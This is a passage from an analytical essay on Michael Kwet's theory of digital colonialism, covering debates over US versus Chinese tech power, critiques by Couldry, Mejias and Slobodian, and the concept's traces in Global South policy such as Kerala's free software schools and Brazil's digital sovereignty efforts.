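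Valente and Grohmann (2024), in *Critical data studies with Latin America*, look for a more nuanced theory in the work of the region's own thinkers, including the philosopher Enrique Dussel and the dependency theorists. Couldry and Mejias already draw on Dussel. Kwet is closer to the dependency theorists, who also argue that rich countries keep poorer ones subordinate in the world economy.

### The United States or China?

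Kwet's choice of coloniser rests largely on figures from the economist Sean Starrs. Starrs took the 2,000 largest listed companies in the *Forbes* ranking, sorted them into 25 sectors and compared countries' shares of the profits. In 2013 US companies had the largest share in 18 sectors. Kwet's 2021 essay gives Starrs's later figures for technology:

| Sector | US share of profits | Chinese share of profits |
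|---|---|---|
| Software and services | 76% | 10% |
| Technology hardware and equipment | 63% | 6% |
| Electronics | 43% | 10% |

Starrs prefers to measure profits rather than national output because production now crosses borders. When a factory in China assembles iPhones, the work adds to China's output, but Apple controls the design and the brand. Kwet adds that outside the US and China, US companies lead in fields including search, operating systems, office software, cloud services and social networks. He writes that most Chinese technology companies dominate only in China. His exceptions are Huawei in 5G networks, Hikvision and Dahua in security cameras, and TikTok.

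The profit shares are weaker evidence than they look. They include profits that US companies make at home, so they do not show who dominates the market in Kenya or Peru. They also leave out companies that had no publicly traded shares when Kwet wrote. Two of his four Chinese exceptions, Huawei and TikTok's owner ByteDance, are therefore missing from the figures he uses to show how little China matters. Kwet's list of products that people use outside the US and China is better evidence for his claim, though it gives no market shares.

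Couldry and Mejias complain that Kwet's 2019 article deals only with US companies and says little about Chinese ones in Africa. They acknowledge that his 2021 essay argues "eloquently" that the American companies have greater global force. Their own theory has two poles, China and the West, although they admit that research on China's data projects in Africa and elsewhere in the South had yet to be done.

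The two sides partly mean different things by colonialism. Kwet counts only one country's power over another. Couldry and Mejias can also apply the term within a country, as when Didi records a passenger's journey in Beijing, so China would be one of their poles of data colonialism even if its companies sold nothing abroad.

Kwet's 2021 figures and his list of products leave out open-weight AI models. The developer publishes the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt a copy. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, which trail the strongest American models, all closed, by some months. A university in Nairobi could run a Chinese model on its own servers without sending the developer any data, and the developer could not switch it off.

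By Kwet's reasoning, releasing an open-weight model gives China less control than a cloud service would, because the company gives up part of its ownership. Open-weight models resemble the free software he recommends, but users seldom get the training data, and without it they cannot rebuild the model or fully check what went into it. China's lead in these models therefore weakens Kwet's claim of American supremacy in AI, but it does not show that China has become a second coloniser.

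Where users' money and data go depends on where they run the models. A school without its own hardware might rent an American company's servers to run a Chinese model, and its fees would go to the United States. If it used the Chinese developer's app, its data would go to China. Couldry and Mejias's complaint has therefore become more serious since 2021. Kwet could treat Chinese companies as marginal in an account of office software, but not in one of AI in the Global South today.

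### What does the word add to "capitalism"?

The historian Quinn Slobodian doubts that the comparison with colonialism adds much. His 2026 essay for The Ideas Letter, "Digital Bandung", argues mainly against Couldry and Mejias and mentions Kwet only once. He welcomes how talk of empire has moved critics' attention from brainwashing to power, land and energy, and he accepts that it can rouse people against real harms, such as pollution from data centres. But he finds it a weak explanation of corporate power, partly because he thinks the writers who use it have too simple a picture of empires.

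Empires usually ruled cheaply, through local people. Slobodian calls these intermediaries "compradors", who found goods for the colonisers or governed on their behalf. Colonial trade was violent and unequal, but it also brought local people things they wanted. Couldry and Mejias mention intermediaries, but Slobodian thinks they miss how central intermediaries were throughout colonialism. Kwet gives them a larger role. His South African examples include Vodacom, the startup CloudEd and a university technology hub, which all had their own reasons to work with US companies.

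Slobodian adds that phones give people real pleasure, from streaming videos to time saved on shopping, and asks what happens if users do not want to be liberated. This is consistent with Kwet's railway analogy, since passengers could enjoy a journey on a line that served the coloniser. Pleasure is a greater obstacle to his remedy, because boycotting Big Tech means giving up things people like, often before there is anything as good to replace them.

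Users may also be shareholders. According to Slobodian, more than half of Americans have money in Big Tech, directly or through pensions and funds. He suggests calling such users "digital creoles", because the companies both exploit and enrich them. This is awkward for Couldry and Mejias, whose theory counts an American user as colonised even if her pension depends on Google's share price. But Slobodian limits the point to the Global North, which helps Kwet's case. When a school in Limpopo pays for American software, part of the profit may go to a retirement account in Ohio, which is close to what Kwet means by an empire.

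Slobodian's last criticism is that the comparison leaves out the state. Nation-states replaced most empires, and in the 1970s and 1980s Latin American governments called for a New International Information Order to reduce industrial countries' control over cables, telephone lines and news services. Slobodian sees two reasons why today's critics rarely ask for anything similar. China, the most successful example of digital nationalism, censors its internet, and writers influenced by Quijano believe formal independence did not bring the liberation it promised. Kwet has a further reason, his anarchist distrust of governments. He puts the US state at the centre of his theory but treats the South African state mostly as a customer. Mohamed and colleagues give at least one example of southern governments acting for themselves, the refusal to sign the Osaka Track.

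Couldry and Mejias (2026) replied on 1 December 2026 in *AI's Colonial Reckoning*. They agree with Slobodian that capitalism still orders the world, and say they want to trace the colonial history that led to its present stage. They insist on separating colonialism from empire. For them, colonialism consists of two principles: a drive to seize vast assets around the world for the benefit of an elite, and a way of thinking that justifies the seizure. Their main example is that AI companies treat almost all the work of writers, artists and musicians as material for training models. They also cite the land and natural resources that AI infrastructure uses.

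The example of land partly answers the objection that data colonialism takes no territory, although a company that buys a site for a data centre does not rule the people around it. The two principles are also very broad. English landlords who enclosed common land seized a valuable asset for an elite and justified it as improvement. Only the global scale in the first principle excludes them from the definition, and capitalism operates on a global scale too. Couldry and Mejias may not mind this, since they believe that capitalism grew out of colonialism and still depends on it. But their definition is then more a way of interpreting capitalism's history than a test for distinguishing colonial companies from merely capitalist ones.

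That interpretation can still be useful. In their 2021 article, Couldry and Mejias argue that looking back over 500 years draws attention to the justifications for taking data, such as progress and "AI for Social Good", and to the racial hierarchies that accompanied earlier versions of those justifications. Someone who studied only monopoly prices could easily miss both. The interpretation also explains why they want changes throughout society, while a critic of monopoly might be satisfied with breaking up or regulating a few companies.

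"Digital imperialism", which Smyrnaios (2026) proposes in *Beyond techno-feudalism*, would suit Kwet's theory better than "digital colonialism". The concept builds on the media scholar Herbert Schiller's work on cultural imperialism in the 1960s and 1970s. It covers monopoly, a changing business elite, the role of the state and the military, rivalry between capitalist powers, and the platforms' hold on public debate. It can include China as a rival power and does not require settlers on land. Kwet could adopt it without changing much, since he already uses "colonialism" and "imperialism" interchangeably and the subtitle of his 2019 article refers to "the new imperialism in the Global South". He would mainly lose some of the force that "colonialism" has for readers whose countries were once colonies.

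## Where have Kwet's ideas entered technology policy in the Global South?

Researchers, journalists and campaigners in the Global South cite Kwet by name, which is the clearest sign of his influence there. A policy that resembles his argument may have developed without his influence, because many other people speak of digital colonialism without drawing on his work, and several governments adopted free software policies more than a decade before he published his theory.

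### The phrase before Kwet

Toussaint Nothias, a communication researcher at New York University, argues that activists were using the idea of digital colonialism before most academics. *An intellectual history of digital colonialism* (Nothias, 2025) describes how digital rights activists from the Global South developed and popularised it over the previous decade. Nothias thinks this helps to explain why scholars in fields as different as law and anthropology arrived at similar theories at about the same time. In *Digital Power Dynamics*, an NYU profile of his work, he adds that the activists in many ways inspired the scholars.

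The phrase also appeared in print in 2013, when the philosopher Roberto Casati published an Italian book against "digital colonialism", and *Governable Stacks against Digital Colonialism* lists a 2016 academic use by Jandrić and Kuzmanić.

That same year, India stopped Facebook's Free Basics. The service relied on zero-rating, the practice of not counting visits to certain websites towards a customer's data allowance. Nothias (2020) recounts in *Access granted* how an Indian group called Save the Internet objected that Facebook was choosing which sites poor people could see. The group said this broke net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Facebook opened the service to any site that met its technical requirements, renamed it from Internet.org to Free Basics, and prompted Indian users to send the regulator a ready-written email of support. The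 regulator banned zero-rated services anyway in February 2016.

The campaign appealed to anti-colonial feeling. Nitin Pai, who co-founded an Indian think tank, said that "foreigners talking down to Indians" would backfire. Marc Andreessen, then on Facebook's board, responded to the ban by suggesting on Twitter that anti-colonialism had been bad for India's economy, and soon had to express regret. But the activists did not share Kwet's politics. Most were middle-class developers, journalists and lawyers who argued that net neutrality would help Indian start-ups, an argument that suited the governing party's ambitions for the technology industry.

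Free Basics continued to spread elsewhere. Nothias tested its website through connections in nearly every African country and found the service live in 28 of them in July 2019. He attributes the lack of protest partly to Facebook's growing contact with civil society groups and partly to activists' concern with other problems, such as internet shutdowns and government surveillance. According to NYU, the *Wall Street Journal* found in 2022 that, because of technical faults, users had been charged about $7.8 million a month for access that Facebook had promised would be free.

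Ellery Biddle, advocacy director of the media organisation Global Voices, called Free Basics "digital colonialism" in July 2017, before Kwet published his theory. No Tech Magazine quotes her complaint that the service made the user "a mostly passive consumer of mostly western corporate content".

### Renata Ávila Pinto's version

Renata Ávila Pinto, a Guatemalan human rights lawyer who now runs the Open Knowledge Foundation, says she began using the term "digital colonialism" nearly two decades ago. In a 2018 interview for the Internet Health Report, she defined it as a "quasi-imperial power" over a vast number of people without their explicit consent, expressed through rules, designs, languages and beliefs. She compared control of data and computing power with earlier empires' control of trade routes and railways. She called the handful of websites available through Free Basics "an information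 diet low in calories", but said that campaigning against the free service could cut off people in Guatemalan villages who had few other sources of information.

In *Digital Sovereignty or Digital Colonialism?*, Ávila Pinto (2018) makes an argument close to Kwet's. She argues that developing countries lack the infrastructure, experts and capital to build their own systems, while trade rules discourage them from favouring domestic suppliers. She concludes that US and Chinese companies can dominate these countries relatively easily.

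In April 2026, Ávila Pinto told the *Green European Journal* that digital colonialism had "never been a Global South vs Global North issue". She now describes it as one per cent of people against the other 99. That claim is hard to reconcile with her 2018 article, which repeatedly contrasts rich and developing countries. By her new definition, a small group of people in California also colonises Europeans and other Americans. This makes her definition as broad as Couldry and Mejias's. Kwet's theory is about one country's power over others, so it cannot treat Californians as colonised.

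She also wants "recalibration", not necessarily the degrowth that Kwet calls for. She proposes a "local stack" of small, manageable systems that serve public needs without passing through American corporations. She and Kwet agree that regulating the companies will not be enough.

### Who cites Kwet?

Slobodian writes in The Ideas Letter that Kwet's 2019 article has more than 1,000 academic citations and that Couldry and Mejias's article on data colonialism has over 2,000. These totals do not show how many citations came from the Global South, or whether any of them affected policy.

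In Brazil, Ferreira, Rosado and colleagues cite the article in their study of data-driven technology in education. In a note, they credit Kwet with adding Microsoft to the usual list of Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon. Their method comes from George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's work on how metaphors shape thought, which they apply to the way people promote these technologies. Kwet then quoted them in his 2021 essay.

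Kwet's theory plays a larger part in Salami (2024), *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa's future development*, a policy paper from a consultancy in Lagos. Salami draws on Kwet to explain how foreign ownership of infrastructure gives companies power over African economies and politics. Salami also quotes Kwet's definition of digital colonialism but credits it to "Longreads", the name of the Transnational Institute's essay site, so a search for Kwet's name would not find the quotation. For AI, Salami uses Mohamed and colleagues' three forms of algorithmic coloniality.

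Salami's remedies are much milder than Kwet's. Salami recommends better laws, ethical standards and a larger African role in international negotiations, and points out that only 36 of Africa's 54 countries had data protection laws and 26 had an authority to enforce them. A government could follow this advice without changing intellectual property or private ownership of the cloud. Kwet's description of dependence seems to gain acceptance more easily than his socialism.

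Journalists have also cited Kwet. Digital Rights Monitor, a Pakistani outlet, quotes him and Ávila Pinto in an article that discusses rules on where companies must store data.

Several organisations have published, supported or profiled Kwet. The Transnational Institute published a second essay, *Digital Ecosocialism*, which is on The Good Robot's reading list. IT for Change, an Indian non-profit, supported his research on free software in Kerala's schools through a media fellowship, and the South African Institute of International Affairs profiles him on its website. Publishing or profiling a writer is weaker evidence of influence than citing him, because an organisation can do it without adopting his views. None of these organisations is a government, and the Transnational Institute is in Amsterdam, outside the Global South.

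### The same language from other sources

Some writers use "digital colonialism" in a different sense from Kwet's. WATHI, a West African think tank, circulated a 2019 law article that defines it as the extraction and control of people's data through networks that Western companies own. This definition is closer to Couldry and Mejias's theory because it starts with data. Salami quotes both this definition and Kwet's without choosing between them. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo (2026) reviewed the competing uses and suggest keeping the phrase for theories of a real continuation of colonialism and calling the metaphorical version "data extractivism".

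Activists also have their own traditions. Truthout's *Mexican Activists Are Building Digital Defenses Against Big Tech Colonialism* describes groups that promote feminist and autonomous servers to protect communities from large platforms. These servers resemble the home servers Kwet once recommended for schools, but the resemblance alone does not show that the groups drew on his work. In *Re-networking digital infrastructure*, Ortiz Freuler (2025) argues for the non-aligned technology movement he has worked on with Couldry and Mejias. His concern with who controls infrastructure is closer to Kwet's subject than most work on data colonialism is.

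The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, which helps govern the country's internet, has supported a project that uses anti-colonial language. *Critical Internet Governance* (Veloso, Wesley and colleagues, 2026) collects 14 papers from a symposium in Rio de Janeiro, on subjects that include Indigenous control of data in Oaxaca, Mexico, and facial recognition in policing. One paper argues for a "decolonial turn" in internet governance, but frames it in terms of coloniality, which is Quijano's term rather than Kwet's.

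### Free software policies older than the theory

Latin American governments were early supporters of free software. According to Ávila Pinto, Brazil and Venezuela adopted measures in 2004, Ecuador followed in 2008, and Uruguay and Bolivia did so in 2013. Uruguay moved its entire education system to open-source software through Plan Ceibal, a programme backed by a law and public money. Without such support, she writes, free software projects struggle to reach many people and to match the speed and quality users expect.

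South Africa is the clearest example of a government holding one of Kwet's positions without having taken it from him. The cabinet's 2007 preference for free software came twelve years before his *Race & Class* article. Research ICT Africa's *African open-source digital infrastructures* (2022) traces the push for government adoption to a fairly small number of people in the early to mid-2000s.

The preference changed little in practice. In 2014, van der Berg's *New platform for open source in SA* reported on a new organisation whose founder was still asking the government to standardise on open source. The European Commission's *Open Source Policy South Africa* (2021) found no central body responsible for developing or supervising such software, and the Commission's *OSS Country Intelligence Report South Africa* describes public-sector use as limited. *Ingesting digital archives into long-term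 storage system through free open-source software* finds that the public sector has yet to make full use of free software in national archives, for example, despite the policy.

The Indian state of Kerala went much further. In *Flying the KITE High against Digital Colonialism* (Bot Populi), Kwet describes how the state's school computing project, founded in 2001, at first relied on Microsoft. Free software activists objected to the cost and the dependence on one supplier. Microsoft then joined the police in raiding schools for pirated copies, which helped bring a teachers' union into the campaign. Linux became an optional subject in 2003, and in 2005 the government announced a complete move to free software.

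By 2011 about 500,000 students were using the system, which Kwet calls the largest public-sector deployment of GNU/Linux in the world at the time. The project trained as many as 150,000 teachers between 2007 and 2012 and later set up computing clubs with more than 100,000 student members. Kerala's activists achieved this without Kwet's theory, and he used their success as part of his evidence that schools could do without Big Tech. The mandate does not apply to private schools, so Ní Chnáimh's statement that all schools in Kerala use free software is too broad.

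The cloud has been harder for Kerala to avoid. During the pandemic, the state project, by then called KITE, began introducing Google's education platform, and Google offered accounts to 4.7 million students and 170,000 teachers. KITE's chief executive told Kwet that the arrangement was temporary and had ended in 2021. The activist Praveen Arimbrathodiyil said that free programs for video lessons existed, but running them for millions of people would be a "massive cost", while Google charged nothing. The episode supports Kwet's view that free licences are not enough when someone else owns the servers.

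Software developers in Kenya have met the same problem. The country's 2019 technology policy favours open source in public administration. For *A Critique of the Emancipatory Promise of Open-Source Software in Digital Health* (2026), Chatikobo and Sekalala studied the diaries of six designers who were building a health application, and interviewed eight senior developers. Open-source tools saved the designers licence fees and made it easier to adapt the application to local conditions. But some could not inspect the data behind Llama, an AI model that Meta promotes as open, and one needed Amazon cloud credits to train it. The designers remained dependent even though they knew the critique, having joined a reading group on digital colonialism during the project.

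Open source can also spread for reasons that have little to do with resisting American power. OpenUK's *Open Source Africa Report* (2026) counts 13 African countries with payment systems built on Mojaloop, including Rwanda's national system, eKash. The Gates Foundation, founded by Microsoft's co-founder, paid for Mojaloop's early development. Rwanda gained a payment system that others can inspect and adapt, but this did little to advance Kwet's political aims.

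### Digital sovereignty in Brazil and the African Union

Digital sovereignty is the capacity of a state or community to control the digital systems and data it depends on. The Ideas Letter essay gives Brazil as an example, citing the country's legal action against Elon Musk's X and its recent push to store data and build data centres domestically. For Kwet, much would depend on who owned those data centres.

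T20 Brasil, a network of research institutes, published a policy brief for the 2024 G20 in Brazil that makes a similar point. The brief warns that hosting a foreign company's data centre does not in itself give Brazil control, and notes that a government agency was planning to attract such centres. It cites the Brazilian scholar Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira on data colonialism, but not Kwet.

The brief's evidence would still fit Kwet's argument about infrastructure-as-debt. Of 646 internet domains belonging to public universities and colleges in Latin America, 76 per cent used Google or Microsoft to host their email. Many institutions joined when the service was free and later had to pay to keep the original terms, while some told staff and students to delete files. The brief recommends that institutions share the cost of public alternatives, as Dutch universities do through a cooperative called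 SURF.

Lapa, Pretto and Coelho describe how the pandemic opened Brazilian public education to private platforms, often through agreements that governments did not make transparent. *Between innovation and dependence* finds that Google has strengthened its position in Brazilian schools through its Classroom software, Chromebook laptops and partnerships with governments.

The African Union promotes open standards in its digital strategy for 2020 to 2030, and has since adopted a data policy framework and a continental AI strategy. Effoduh and Mudeyi (2025), in *TWAILing AI Governance*, call the AI strategy an act of defiance against "digital coloniality". They base this on Third World Approaches to International Law, a school of legal thought that studies how international law maintains global hierarchies. Their interpretation does not show that the strategy's drafters had digital colonialism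 in mind, let alone Kwet's theory of it.

Effoduh and Mudeyi also warn that companies and foreign states could easily get round the data framework unless governments enforce it. They praise Nigeria for requiring companies to store certain data inside the country, but that rule does not settle who owns the servers. Building public servers is expensive, and Inkstick's *In the Data Age, Digital Sovereignty Is a Decolonization Project* points out that countries in the Global South often lack the money and technical capacity for rapid change.
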